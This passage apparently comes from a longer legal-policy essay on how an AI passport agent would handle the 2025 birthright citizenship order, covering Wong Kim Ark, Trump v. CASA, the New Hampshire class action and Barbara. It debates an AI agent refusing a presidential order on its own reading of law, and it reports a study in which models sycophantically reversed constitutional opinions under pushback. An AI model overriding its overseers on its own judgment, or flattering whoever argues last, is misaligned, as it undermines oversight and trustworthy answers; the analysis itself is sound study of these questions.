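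*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) argues that AI models already act like judges when they interpret rules and choose between courses of action. Telling the agent which reading to apply only moves that role to whoever writes the instruction.

Defenders of the official reading seem right that a model's own opinion of the Constitution deserves little authority, since nobody appointed the model and it isn't accountable to voters or an appeals court. But an agent can refuse the President's reading without relying on its own authority if it applies an existing Supreme Court decision. If the Court had already decided the girl's case in *Wong Kim Ark*, it had in effect forbidden the refusal 127 years before she applied, and even an agent that deferred to the President until a court said otherwise should have issued the passport. Whether the agent should defer to the President therefore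 matters most when the existing precedents are unclear.

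## How clear the law was before and after the ruling

An AI agent that refused to apply the birthright order would only have been doing what careful officials are supposed to do if the order was plainly unlawful, but its refusal would look more like software overruling the President if the law was unsettled. The evidence is mixed. Every lower-court judge who reached the question in 2025 decided against the order, but only five of the nine justices held that it violated the Constitution.

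### The record before the Supreme Court ruled

John Coughenour, a federal judge in Seattle appointed by Ronald Reagan, heard the first challenge on January 23, 2025, three days after Trump signed the order. He called the order "blatantly unconstitutional" and said that in four decades on the bench he couldn't remember a case where the question was so clear. Within a month, judges in Maryland, New Hampshire and Massachusetts had also concluded that the order was probably unlawful. Two Republican and two Democratic presidents had appointed the four judges. Justice Thomas's Supreme Court dissent cites six rulings from 2025 in which these courts blocked the order.

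Two appeals courts also ruled against the order. In July 2025, two Ninth Circuit judges found it unconstitutional, while the third judge on the panel thought the states had no standing to sue and did not reach the question. Three First Circuit judges ruled unanimously against the order in October. In all, nine lower-court judges considered whether the order was lawful, and none sided with the government.

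That record may overstate the agreement among judges generally, because the plaintiffs chose where to sue. *Wong Kim Ark* also binds lower-court judges, so their rulings are better evidence of what the precedent required than of what the justices would do with it. But the precedent binds a passport agent too, so those rulings are probably the better guide for the agent.

The justices had described the rule broadly several times since 1898. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote in 1927 that Justice Gray's opinion "establishes" birth within the country's jurisdiction as the rule for nationality. In the 1957 and 1985 cases that Chief Justice Roberts cited, the government was trying to deport a couple, and the justices treated the couple's American-born child as a citizen. But nobody contested the child's citizenship in either case, so the justices' assumption is weaker authority than a decision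 on the question would be.

The executive branch had read the law the same way. Justice Kavanaugh found that from 1940 until 2025 it had consistently recognized only the exceptions listed in *Wong Kim Ark*, and the government did not dispute this. In 1995 the Office of Legal Counsel endorsed citizenship for the children of visitors and of people present unlawfully. An agent told to follow the executive's official reading would therefore have approved the Texas girl's passport under every president from Franklin Roosevelt to Joe Biden.

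Sources disagree on whether the practice goes back further. Just Security's *Counting the Votes in the Supreme Court's Birthright Citizenship Decision* puts it at 127 years, from *Wong Kim Ark* to the order. Thomas cited a 1910 Justice Department report that called it "very doubtful" whether a court would ever treat a temporary visitor's child as having all the rights of a citizen. In 1921 Richard Flournoy, a government lawyer who argued that such children were citizens, conceded that *Wong Kim Ark* had not directly decided the point. But Just Security quotes a 1938 State Department letter that describes a similarly broad view as long established. Counting from the late 1930s is safer and still gives more than 85 years, so nobody processing passports in January 2025 would have worked under any other rule.

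### How the nine justices divided

The Supreme Court ruled against the order by six votes to three. But Kavanaugh, one of the six, relied only on the citizenship statute and disagreed with the other five about the Constitution.

| Justice | Did the order violate the Citizenship Clause? | Did it violate the citizenship statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett, Jackson | Yes | No separate ruling |
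| Kavanaugh | No | Yes |
| Thomas | Not for children whose parents were domiciled abroad; he left open whether parents present unlawfully could have a US domicile | No, to the same extent, because the statute means what the Clause means |
| Gorsuch | Joined Thomas, but doubted that the order was lawful for children whose parents had settled permanently | Joined Thomas |
| Alito | Not for children who automatically received a foreign nationality | No separate discussion |

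### Kavanaugh's argument from the statute

Kavanaugh thought the justices should have decided the case on the statute, which he found straightforward, and left the Constitution alone.

From 1866 until 1940, the statute on citizenship by birth used the phrase "not subject to any foreign power", which the justices argued over at length. Congress replaced it in the Nationality Act of 1940 with the Clause's own words, "subject to the jurisdiction thereof". Congress kept those words in the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952, and they remain in the statute today.

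By 1940, the decision in *Wong Kim Ark* was 42 years old, and Kavanaugh read it as allowing no exceptions beyond those it listed. Courts usually presume that when Congress reuses words the Supreme Court has already interpreted, it also adopts the interpretation. Kavanaugh reasoned that if Congress had wanted to add exceptions, it would hardly have copied a phrase that the Court had said allowed no more.

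He thought the executive branch's consistent practice after 1940 confirmed his view, and noted that Congress had passed none of the many bills its members had proposed over the previous 30 years to restrict birthright citizenship. He concluded that the President could not add the order's two exceptions unless Congress changed the statute.

On the Constitution, he reached the opposite conclusion. He would let courts add exceptions for new circumstances that resemble the old ones, and he thought large-scale illegal immigration and temporary visits were both new circumstances, the latter given how much travel and immigration law had changed. To show the resemblance, he looked for what the four old exceptions had in common. He found only that the parents were citizens of another nation and not of the United States, which is equally true of the parents covered by the order.

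He also thought it odd to favor people who broke immigration law over those who followed it and had their children abroad while they waited. He concluded that Congress could enact the order's exceptions as a statute, but took no position on whether it should.

Roberts objected that this principle is too broad because it also applies to Wong Kim Ark's parents. Kavanaugh accepted that Wong was a citizen on the facts of his case, but he did not fully explain why a principle based on the parents' foreign citizenship would not exclude Wong. Kavanaugh's statutory argument is considerably more developed than his constitutional one and does not depend on it.

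### What the statute offers an agent

Kavanaugh's reasoning would have let an agent decline to apply the order without choosing a method of interpreting the Constitution. Congress can grant citizenship to people who don't have it under the Constitution, as it has done for many children born abroad to American parents. Justice Alito made this point in his dissent. So even if Thomas was right about what the Clause meant in 1868, the Texas girl could still be a citizen under the statute Congress passed in 1940. An agent that found the evidence about Senator Trumbull too mixed to support a conclusion could leave it unresolved.

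The statute also weakens the democratic argument for deferring to the President. An agent that relies on the statute to refuse an order is applying a rule that elected legislators wrote and can amend by an ordinary vote, whereas voters can't easily change the Constitution.

The agent would still need a method for reading statutes, and it would have to accept the presumption that Congress adopts the Court's interpretations. The narrower ground also doesn't settle whether the agent may act on its conclusion, because Executive Order 14215 makes the President's legal opinions controlling for employees on statutes as well as the Constitution. But the agent would have fewer contested choices to make, and a supervisor could check them in an afternoon.

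### The case for giving identical words identical meaning

Thomas answered Kavanaugh in a part of his dissent that Gorsuch joined. He argued that the 1940 Act was a codification, meaning that it gathered scattered laws into one code. By convention, new wording in a codification does not change the law unless it does so clearly. Thomas thought that the old wording and the Clause both required domicile, so copying the Clause could not have removed the requirement. He quoted another writer, who said it "would be surprising" if Congress had departed from the constitutional standard by enacting its exact language.

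The same phrase can mean different things in two laws on the same subject, because people can adopt the same words at different times, knowing different things. An order could therefore comply with one law and violate the other, though it is reasonable to find that strange. For example, if a landlord and tenant sign a lease after a court has interpreted one of its standard clauses, they would normally expect the clause to mean what the court decided, even if the person who first drafted it had meant something else.

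Thomas's account of the 1930s also undermines his argument. He wrote, citing a 1939 congressional committee document, that the Roosevelt administration had adopted the view that the Clause covered visitors' children. A committee that Roosevelt had appointed drafted the new code. If Congress was codifying the law as officials then applied it, the rule it codified included the Texas girl. Thomas needs "existing law" to mean the correct reading of the 1860s texts, whatever officials believed in 1940, which is a possible but less natural view of codification.

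Only three justices discussed the statute separately, and two of them rejected Kavanaugh's argument. But the five justices in the majority thought the Clause's words covered these children, and nothing in their opinion suggests that the same words mean less in the statute. By implication, six justices read the statute in the girl's favor. The New Hampshire court had also found that the order violated the statute and the Constitution.

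### Gorsuch on facial challenges

The families brought a facial challenge, meaning they tried to stop the government from applying the order to anyone. In an as-applied challenge, plaintiffs contest only what a rule does to particular people. Gorsuch, in his separate Supreme Court dissent, relied on the test from *United States v. Salerno* (1987), under which a facial challenge fails unless "no set of circumstances" exists in which the rule would be lawful. He thought the order was lawful for the children of temporary visitors, which was enough under that test to defeat the challenge.

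Gorsuch stressed that an order can survive a facial challenge and still be unlawful for many of the people it covers. He wondered how the government could say that parents who had settled in the United States long ago were not domiciled there. The Court had long held that everyone has a domicile somewhere, so he asked where else theirs could be.

A justice who dissented in *Barbara* therefore did not necessarily support every refusal the order required. This matters to an agent because, like a judge hearing an as-applied challenge, it decides one application at a time. Gorsuch's dissent supports issuing a passport to the boy in Ohio, whose parents had settled unlawfully ten years earlier, more than it supports refusing him one. But it supports refusing one to the Texas girl, at least if her mother intended to go home after finishing her studies.

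Just Security argues that the 5 to 4 count is misleading because the justices' reasoning implies a majority of at least 7 to 2, and perhaps 8 to 1, against denying citizenship to children whose mothers were in the country unlawfully. Most of those mothers live in the United States and intend to stay, so their children would be citizens under Thomas and Gorsuch's own test. Kavanaugh might join the majority too, because he read *Wong Kim Ark* as covering these children and did not argue for overruling it.

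This count is presented with too much confidence, because neither Thomas nor Gorsuch decided whether people present unlawfully can have a domicile. Kavanaugh also wrote that a statute with the order's exceptions "would pass constitutional muster", which is hard to read as a vote against such a statute. But the analysis shows that the larger part of the order had much less support than four votes. Only Alito and Kavanaugh clearly accepted that part, and Alito limited his conclusion to children who acquire duties to another country at birth.

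### What a 5 to 4 split proves about January 2025

The close vote on the Constitution is weak evidence that the law was unclear when Trump signed the order. The justices were free to decide whether *Wong Kim Ark* was right to close the list of exceptions, but an agent had to decide only whether the case had closed it, and Kavanaugh agreed with the majority on that question. The 6 to 3 vote on the judgment is a better guide for the agent because it reflects what the precedents and the statute required together.

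The order was also further from surviving than the constitutional vote suggests, because the government needed to win over two more justices. If only one justice in the majority had adopted Thomas's view, the order would still have lost 5 to 4, since Kavanaugh would still have voted against it on the statute.

A six-to-three vote is still a real division, though, and an agent in January 2025 could not have known even how the vote would split. The three dissenters' narrow reading of *Wong Kim Ark* had some support in its passages about domicile. "Blatantly unconstitutional" is a fair description of what the order did to the boy in Ohio, who may be a citizen even under the government's preferred theory if domicile has its ordinary meaning. The Texas girl's claim was strong and supported by decades of practice, but a competent lawyer could credibly argue against it.

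The result also does not prove that the law was clear. Courts sometimes reach the right answer to a hard question by one vote. An agency would judge its agent unfairly if it treated every 5 to 4 ruling as having been obvious all along, or if it accepted every dissent as an excuse.

### Doubt or motivated argument

Some of the disagreement among experts began only after the order was issued. Justice Thomas wrote that the President's initiative had "generated a groundswell of new scholarship" about the Clause. Several of the works he listed date from 2026, including a newspaper article published the day before the justices heard argument and an essay published eight days after the argument. Justice Jackson described these writers' side as "a handful of revisionist commentators" and accused it of distorting history to support its aims.

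The government's arguments also changed. According to Just Security, the Justice Department first argued that the Clause requires exclusive American jurisdiction, then dropped the argument before the case reached the justices. During Trump's first term, the department had told an appeals court that a woman who overstayed her tourist visa had shown she was domiciled in California. In *Barbara* it argued that people without permission to stay cannot be domiciled in the United States at all. The government seems to have looked for a theory to fit the order rather than based the order on a theory, although governments do change their legal positions, and the appeals court had rejected the department's earlier position on domicile.

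But some of the doubts predated the order by decades. Peter Schuck and Rogers Smith questioned the birthplace rule in 1985. Senator Harry Reid, a Democrat, sponsored a bill against it in 1993. Richard Posner, a widely cited appeals judge, wrote in 2003 that he doubted a constitutional amendment was needed to end it. According to the Congressional Research Service, a brief filed in 2004 urged the justices to reconsider the long-standing practice. These people thought the question was open when no president was asking them to. They were a minority, and none of them had persuaded Congress or a court to act.

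Thomas and Gorsuch also declined to endorse the government's claim that unlawfully present parents can never have a domicile. Someone merely looking for a way to uphold the order would probably have accepted that claim, so their reluctance is some evidence that they meant what they wrote about domicile.

An agent can't reliably judge scholars' motives, and it mostly doesn't need to. The Civil War draft records that Ilan Wurman discussed are equally good evidence whatever his reasons for looking at them. Motives matter more when someone counts experts instead of examining their arguments, because fifty new articles might reflect independent judgments or just an executive order that made the subject fashionable.

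If an agent defers whenever serious lawyers are willing to defend the President's reading, a president can secure that deference by signing an order, because the Justice Department will then defend it and sympathetic scholars will write about it. An agency could guard against this by asking what doubt existed before the order and whether any court had acted on it. By that test, the doubt about the Texas girl was real but small. A model trained on text from 2026 might assess that doubt very differently, because its training data would include far more about the controversy than the data for a model trained two years earlier.

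### Congress and the President since June 2026

On the day of the ruling, Trump said that he could "easily make it up in Congress through Legislation", according to ABC News' *Trump says 'too bad' SCOTUS upheld birthright citizenship* (2026). *Trump turns to Congress for birthright citizenship lifeline* (Datoc and Lim, 2026) also reported his call for a new law. However, *Birthright citizenship ruling forces GOP to rethink path after Supreme Court loss* (Deese, 2026) described Republicans as having few options left.

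On July 9, Representative John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, introduced the Birthright Citizenship Clarification Act, H.R. 9633, which would write both of the order's exceptions into the citizenship statute. His spokesman predicted that all six conservative justices would uphold the bill, although two of them, Roberts and Barrett, had just held that the Constitution forbids those exceptions. Members of Congress introduced at least two similar bills on July 14.

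Such a law would remove Kavanaugh's ground for ruling against the order, but not the majority's. An agent with the Texas girl's file would then have an act of Congress that conflicted with a Supreme Court decision about the Constitution, and the decision would control unless the justices overruled it. When the Congressional Research Service reviewed the options on August 13, it mentioned a constitutional amendment as a way to override *Barbara*. An amendment proposed by Congress needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses and then three-fourths of the states. Congress could instead write the majority's reading into the statute.

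Trump issued a narrower order in August, which two judges have since blocked. It concerns some children whose status is less certain after *Barbara* than the Texas girl's. The children of parents who paid to arrange an American birth are a fairly easy case, because Roberts's rule covers the child of even a one-day visitor, and the dissenters complained that it covered birth tourists.

Children of foreign government employees are harder to classify. Roberts described *Wong Kim Ark* as excluding the children of ambassadors and "other representatives of foreign sovereigns", and a government lawyer could argue that an ordinary embassy clerk is such a representative. But in its 1938 letter, the State Department treated a French consul's child, born in New York, as a citizen because consuls are not diplomats. An agent handling such a case would have a recent Supreme Court decision to apply but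 would still have to work out how far this exception extends.

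## What the courts' orders required, and of whom, after Trump v. CASA

An agency could avoid the argument about the Citizenship Clause by having its agent follow court orders alone. The agent then does what the department tells it unless three things are true on the day it decides:

1. An injunction against the birthright order is in force.
2. The injunction binds the State Department.
3. The injunction protects this child.

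If all three are true, the agent ignores the order and issues the passport. If any is false and the order has taken effect, the agent refuses.

This orders-only rule is attractive because it leaves constitutional questions to judges, who can hold a department in contempt if it disobeys them. It also gives the agent much less to read than if it had to study the history of the 1860s. In the spring of 2025 the agent would have had to read almost nothing, because three universal injunctions were in place before the first births the order covered, and any one of them protected every child in the country. After June 27 it would have had to read the courts' orders more carefully.

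### What the justices decided in *CASA*

In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), the government asked the Supreme Court to narrow the three injunctions so that they protected only those who had sued. It did not ask the Court to uphold the order, so the question was only about remedies. The Judiciary Act of 1789 gave federal courts power over suits "in equity", the branch of law under which judges order people to do something or stop doing it. By six votes to three, the justices held that this power probably does not let a judge stop the government from applying a policy to people who are not in the case.

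Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, started from *Grupo Mexicano* (1999), which limits federal courts to the kinds of equitable remedy that existed when the country was founded. She found nothing like a universal injunction in the English Court of Chancery, whose orders generally covered only the parties. American judges long followed the same practice. In *Scott v. Donald* (1897), the Supreme Court ruled for a man whose alcohol officials had confiscated under a state law, but refused to extend the injunction to everyone else whose rights the law threatened.

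Some scholars date the first universal injunction to 1963. Justice Barrett cited a count of about 127 issued between then and 2023, three quarters of them during the presidencies from George W. Bush to Joe Biden. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, pointed to older examples, including a 1913 order that protected newspaper publishers who had not asked for protection. Barrett answered that even these came more than a century after the founding, and that the justices in those cases had not considered whether the remedy was proper.

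The challengers also relied on the principle that a judge may give the people who sue "complete relief". Barrett accepted the principle but thought it didn't help them. If a judge orders a woman to turn down her music for one neighbor, the other neighbors benefit too, because the music can't be turned down for only one house. An injunction about citizenship is easier to confine. A pregnant plaintiff has complete relief once the government has to recognize her child as a citizen, whether or not the injunction also protects other women's children.

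None of this reasoning concerns who is a citizen, and Barrett stressed that the question was not before the justices. The later votes support her point, since she, Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority in *CASA* and then voted against the order in *Barbara*.

One passage is especially relevant to an orders-only agent. "No one disputes that the Executive has a duty to follow the law," Barrett wrote, but judges do not have "unbridled authority to enforce this obligation", and the law sometimes forbids them to do so. Her example was *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which the justices concluded that James Madison had broken the law but that they lacked jurisdiction to order him to obey it.

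Madison still had a legal duty even though the justices could not enforce it. Similarly, an illegal refusal remains illegal without an injunction, although an orders-only agent would act as if it were lawful. A department could adopt the orders-only rule for other reasons, such as distrust of the agent's legal judgment, but it could not cite *CASA* as authority for treating children whom no injunction protects as noncitizens.

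### What *CASA* left open

Twenty-two states, the District of Columbia and San Francisco had sued. They argued that the order would cost them federal money for programs such as Medicaid and force them to check the immigration status of every child's parents. A judge in Massachusetts had decided that only a universal injunction would fully protect the plaintiffs, because families move and a child born in one state may need services in another.

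The government proposed two narrower remedies. A judge could bar it from applying the order in the states that had sued, including to children who lived there but were born elsewhere, or could require it to treat the children as eligible for federally funded benefits. The choice would matter to a passport agent, because under the second remedy a baby in New Jersey could receive Medicaid while the State Department refused her a passport. Barrett left the lower courts to decide how much relief the states needed. The Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group that tracks such litigation, records that the Massachusetts judge, Leo Sorokin, later kept his original injunction in force.

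The majority also left class actions available, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Barrett traced them to the "bill of peace", a Chancery suit that could settle a claim shared by a whole group. The government pointed out that a class action also puts its members at risk, because a loss binds all of them. Without a class, if one challenger loses, others can still try before another judge. Justice Alito warned in a concurrence that if judges certified nationwide classes too readily, the universal injunction would "return from the grave" under another name.

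In *CASA*, the justices postponed the order's ban on documents for 30 days, until July 27, but allowed agencies to start writing and publishing guidance at once. People who had already sued kept their protection, and everyone else had a month to get protection before the ban took effect.

### The dissents

Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Jackson, argued that the government had no right to enforce a plainly unconstitutional order against anyone, so an injunction that protected everyone did not harm it. She thought the government had asked only about remedies because it could not have won on citizenship. She listed what an unprotected newborn could lose, including a Social Security number, food assistance, Medicaid and possibly the right to stay in the country. She advised parents to file class actions promptly.

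Jackson wrote separately that the majority's decision required the government to obey the Constitution toward plaintiffs who have an injunction, but let it choose whether to obey toward people who have not sued. She predicted that the people left unprotected would disproportionately be "the poor, the uneducated, and the unpopular", who often can't find a lawyer in time.

Barrett accused Jackson of "embracing an imperial Judiciary". She wrote that if a single trial judge's opinion bound the whole executive branch, a judge in Alaska could hold a criminal statute unconstitutional and prosecutors in Maryland would have to stop using it, which she thought nobody would accept. Jackson replied that a trial judge's reasoning does not have the force of a judgment by itself. She was arguing that judges should be able to order the government to stop breaking the law altogether.

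The Alaska example is a good reason not to build an agent that changes its behavior everywhere whenever one trial judge publishes an opinion. But it is a weak objection to an agent that applies *United States v. Wong Kim Ark*, a Supreme Court precedent that binds the judges in both Alaska and Maryland. Jackson's two zones are a fair description of how an orders-only agent would sort its files.

### The New Hampshire class

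Lawyers for the families filed a class action in New Hampshire within hours of the *CASA* ruling. They asked for a class of all current and future children covered by the order, together with their parents. Under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, they had to show four things about the group:

- It was too large for its members to join the suit one by one.
- Its members shared questions of law or fact.
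- The claims of the people who sued were typical of the rest.
- Those people would protect everyone's interests.

They also had to show that the government had acted on grounds that applied to the whole group. The birthright order seems nearly ideal for this procedure, since it applied one rule to many children and raised one main legal question. The government still opposed certification. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2025) noted that the government had told the justices a nationwide class was the right way to seek nationwide protection. The government's lawyer had actually told them that Rule 23 was the right route but that the government would probably oppose a class.

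Judge Joseph Laplante of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire ruled from the bench on July 10, thirteen days after *CASA*. He provisionally certified a class of the children to whom the order denied citizenship, but not their parents. Provisional certification let him protect the class members while the case continued. The ruling was the first of its kind since *CASA*, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Trump birthright citizenship order in nationwide class action case* (2025).

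Judge Laplante (2025), in *Order Granting Petitioners' Motion for Classwide Preliminary Injunction*, barred the Departments of State, Homeland Security and Agriculture, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, and the heads of all four from enforcing the birthright citizenship order. He suspended his ruling for seven days so that the government could appeal. The injunction therefore took effect on July 17, ten days before the ban on documents could have begun.

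A passport agent could easily follow this injunction. Laplante had defined the class by the order's own terms, so it included every child born since February 20 whom the order excluded from citizenship. The agent would not have needed the parents' immigration papers. If the order did not cover a child, it gave the agent no reason to refuse her a passport, and if it did cover her, the injunction forbade the agent to apply it.

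An agent at the Social Security Administration would have found Laplante's injunction harder to use, because it did not name that agency. An injunction can also bind people who knowingly act together with a named defendant, so a lawyer could have argued that this one reached Social Security officials who helped carry out the executive order. But that argument is not obvious from the text, and an agent that checked only whether its own agency was listed would have had to look for protection in the other lawsuits, even though the girl's citizenship could hardly depend on which agencies her lawyers had sued.

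The government appealed and, according to the Supreme Court docket, asked the justices on September 26 to take the case before the appeals court had decided it. At the *CASA* argument in May, the government's lawyer had told them that the merits needed more time in the lower courts. The justices took the case, and their decision in *Barbara* affirmed Laplante's ruling.

### The July 2025 guidance

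Kavanaugh had asked during the *CASA* argument what would happen to a newborn on the day after the order took effect. Solicitor General D. John Sauer, arguing for the government, answered that hospitals would do nothing different. According to the Supreme Court transcript, he said federal officials would "have to figure that out" when it came to identifying which babies the order covered, perhaps by asking for documents that showed a parent's lawful presence. Kavanaugh asked whether they would do this for all newborns, and Sauer said that nobody knew yet, because the injunctions had stopped agencies from planning.

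The agencies produced their plans in July, and USCIS published its definitions on July 25. The American Immigration Lawyers Association's summary, *USCIS Implementation Plan for Executive Order 14160 Limiting Birthright Citizenship* (2025), describes the definitions as applying only if the courts let the order proceed. Also on July 25, the Department of Health and Human Services issued *Guidance on Protecting the Meaning and Value of American Citizenship* (2025), which sets rules for how its benefit programs verify citizenship.

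The State Department's plan for passports was the most direct answer to Kavanaugh's question. Staff would have asked for proof of a parent's status with every newborn's application. A mother's status would have been enough if she was, for example, a refugee or a conditional permanent resident, but a student visa was not on the list of qualifying statuses.

Publishing these plans did not violate any injunction, since the justices had expressly allowed guidance. But they could easily have misled an agent searching the department's files for instructions. The State Department's plan has a form number, a list of qualifying statuses, a procedure for staff, and a notice near the top that none of it is in effect. An agent that retrieved the list without the notice would have started refusing passports in violation of a federal judge's order.

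The plan also left unclear whether it would have covered the Texas girl, who was born in April. It would have applied to children born "on or after the effective date", but it did not give the date. The order itself covered births from February 20, but *CASA* had postponed the ban until July 27. If the department meant July 27, the plan would not have covered her. An orders-only agent would have had to interpret the President's order to decide, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

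### Rulings in other people's cases

Courts decide many questions without issuing an injunction that covers the next applicant. An appeals court hearing one family's case might rule that the citizenship order is unconstitutional. The ruling would be a precedent for trial judges in that court's region, or circuit, but the judgment would protect only the family. An agency using the orders-only rule has to decide whether such a ruling counts as a court order.

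Kagan asked Sauer whether the government would stop applying the order throughout the Second Circuit, which includes New York, if the appeals court there ruled against it. Sauer said that the government's general practice was to respect circuit precedent within the circuit, but that there were exceptions, and he would not commit to doing so for this order. When Barrett asked what the government would do in the week after such a ruling, he said, "Generally, we follow that," and she pointed out that he was still saying "generally".

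Sauer agreed that if the Supreme Court held a policy unconstitutional, the government could not successfully enforce it against anyone, whether or not they had been parties to the case. He said he would respect the Court's opinions as well as its judgments, but for lower courts he promised to respect the judgments and not necessarily the opinions.

The government has some legal basis for this distinction. Under *United States v. Mendoza* (1984), losing to one person does not stop it from arguing the same point against someone else, which lets several courts consider a hard question. But that rule concerns what government lawyers may argue in the next case, and it doesn't follow that officials should keep refusing documents in a circuit whose judges have already held the refusals unconstitutional. Any family there that sued could expect to win, so the government could successfully refuse only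 those who did not sue.

An AI agent would make this even harder. Sauer's practice depends on the circuit where a case arises, but the State Department could process an Idaho family's application in another state, and a model running in a data center has no obvious circuit. The department would have to tell the agent which circuit's precedents to follow, perhaps those of the circuit where the family could sue.

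### Seven newborns with the same family circumstances

The table compares seven children whose parents are in the same position as the Texas girl's. None of the parents has sued or belongs to an organization that has. Each agent works for the State Department and decides the application a week after the birth. The agent applying the Clause reads it in line with *Wong Kim Ark*, as the majority later did in *Barbara*.

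The last three rows are hypothetical and assume that no judge certified a class, that the lower courts limited the states' protection to their own residents, and that the order took effect on July 27. New Jersey was among the states that sued, while Texas and Idaho supported the government.

| Place and date of birth | Court orders in force | Orders-only agent | Agent applying the Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
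| Texas, April 10, 2025 | Universal injunctions | Issues | Issues |
| Texas, July 1, 2025 | *CASA*, with the ban postponed | Issues, because the ban has not taken effect | Issues |
| Texas, August 1, 2025 | Class-wide injunction | Issues | Issues |
| Texas, July 8, 2026 | Class-wide injunction, affirmed in *Barbara* | Issues | Issues |
| New Jersey, August 1, 2025 (no class) | Injunction for residents of the states that sued | Issues | Issues |
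| Texas, August 1, 2025 (no class) | None that protects her | Refuses | Issues |
| Idaho, August 1, 2025 (no class) | None that protects her, but the Ninth Circuit has ruled the order unconstitutional | Refuses, unless it also follows circuit precedent | Issues |

Given the actual sequence of orders, the two agents would always have made the same decision. This favors the orders-only rule, since an agent following it would have issued a passport to each of these children without having to interpret the Fourteenth Amendment. But the agreement depended on lawyers filing within hours, a judge ruling within two weeks, and a class that happened to match the executive order exactly. In early July, the orders-only agent would have issued passports only because the justices had given the government a month to prepare.

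Without the class, two babies born on the same day to parents with identical papers would have received different answers because one family lived in New Jersey and the other in Texas. If the Texas family later moved to New Jersey, the agent would have had to reverse its refusal. Sotomayor called this kind of scheme unworkable. Kavanaugh, who joined the *CASA* majority, wrote that applying a major federal policy in some states but not others is often hard to sustain.

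The agent would also have needed facts that don't appear on a passport application. The organizations that sued had more than 680,000 members across all 50 states, and hundreds of them were expecting babies. To protect only those babies, the agent would have had to find out whether each mother was a member. The organizations objected that their members would have to identify themselves to the government, which is a lot to ask of a woman without lawful status. There can also be many injunctions to track. Sauer himself mentioned a New Deal policy that drew about 1,600, each protecting individual plaintiffs.

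A defender of the orders-only rule could reply that these are defects in the law of remedies, which Congress can change, and that an agent should not repair them by acting on its own view of the Constitution. This is reasonable if families can get to court quickly, but much less so if they can't, because their children's claims to citizenship are as good as those of the children whose parents sued.

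An injunction binds particular officials in their treatment of particular people, but the Clause applies to every birth in the country. The two agents therefore act differently whenever a court's order leaves some people unprotected, as it often must after *CASA* even when the judge thinks the policy unconstitutional. How often this happens depends on matters such as class certification and state standing, which are unrelated to the meaning of "jurisdiction".

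The agent applying the Clause must also obey court orders. If it had adopted Justice Thomas's reading and concluded in August 2025 that the Texas girl was not a citizen, it would still have had to issue her passport, because the State Department was under an injunction and had to obey it until a higher court lifted it. Every agent therefore needs to know which injunctions bind its department, whatever method it uses to read the Constitution. The method affects the decision for children whom no injunction protects.

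## How AI models interpret the Constitution when tested

An agency that tells its AI agent to follow precedent or original meaning assumes that the model will apply that method and won't abandon its answer when someone objects. Researchers have tested models on other constitutional questions, on the wording of insurance contracts and on the votes of Supreme Court justices. Little of this evidence concerns the birthright order directly, and some of it comes from models that developers have since replaced.

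### Two models as Supreme Court justices

*Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, by Coan and Surden, reports the most direct test of interpretive instructions. In 2024 the two law professors asked ChatGPT (using GPT-4) and Claude 3 Opus to act as Supreme Court justices and write three-page opinions on two questions. One was whether all bans on elective abortion before viability are unconstitutional, which the Court considered in *Dobbs* (2022). The other was whether to overrule *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), which let universities consider race in admissions. The models had to apply the law as it stood on June 1, 2022, when precedent still protected abortion and permitted affirmative action.

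Coan and Surden asked each question under four different instructions. The two models agreed with each other every time.

| Instruction | Abortion | Affirmative action |
|---|---|---|
| No method named | Followed precedent | Followed precedent |
| Liberal living constitutionalism, which lets the Constitution's meaning develop over time | Followed precedent | Followed precedent |
| Originalism, named in a few words | Overruled precedent | Overruled precedent |
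| Originalism, with detailed instructions | Followed precedent | Reported inconsistently |

When not told which method to use, both models followed Supreme Court precedent, as a lower-court judge would have had to. Coan and Surden had expected this because a language model predicts likely text and so tends to favor established positions. In early 2025, a model with no instructions about the Texas girl might therefore have applied the long-prevailing reading of *Wong Kim Ark*, but that is an extrapolation from two questions about other parts of constitutional law.

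The two originalist instructions gave opposite results on abortion. The detailed version told the models to treat the original meaning as settled only if at least 75% of the public at the time would have recognized it. Otherwise they could consider precedent, prudence and moral reasoning, among other things. Both versions are recognizably originalist, so an agency that wrote only "be an originalist" would have left the models to make the choice that decided the case. On affirmative action, Coan and Surden's table shows both models overruling *Grutter* under the detailed version, but they write in the text that the models followed precedent on both questions, so only the abortion result is safe to rely on.

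Given the short originalist instruction, both models voted to forbid affirmative action, even though Coan and Surden describe a fairly strong academic consensus that it is consistent with the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment. They suggest that the models had learned to associate originalism with political conservatism and answered accordingly. Knowledge of the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against affirmative action may also explain the result. Claude 3 Opus came out in March 2024, and an instruction to apply the law of 2022 does not erase what a model has learned about later rulings.

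Either explanation would be a problem for an agency that wanted a genuine originalist. Its agent might refuse the Texas girl because conservative politicians supported the order, without weighing what Senator Trumbull said about temporary residents or the Romani.

### Reversals under counterargument

Coan and Surden then gave each model standard counterarguments to its answers. When a model followed precedent on abortion, for example, they replied that the Constitution never mentions abortion and that states widely prohibited it when the Fourteenth Amendment was adopted. Both models reversed themselves in all eight cases. Coan and Surden call this sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

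Under some instructions, these models switched from finding a constitutional right to abortion to rejecting one, and under another they switched the other way. A judge can rightly change her mind after hearing a good argument, but the strength of either side's arguments doesn't easily explain changes in both directions.

The wording of the request probably contributed to the model's reversals. For the abortion question, Coan and Surden asked the model to consider their points and then "rewrite your decision", which a model could easily take as a request for a different decision. They also supplied arguments for only one side at a time. The model might have reversed itself less often if they had supplied arguments from both sides and asked it to keep or change its answer.

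The girl's parents might send the passport agent a lawyer's letter explaining *Wong Kim Ark*, and a supervisor might reply with the domicile theory. If the agent agreed with each of them in turn, its final answer would depend on who wrote last.

Coan and Surden describe their work as a simple simulation and caution against generalizing strongly from it. Developers have since replaced both models several times. The reversals are therefore a reason to test current models for the same weakness, but they don't establish that current models have it.

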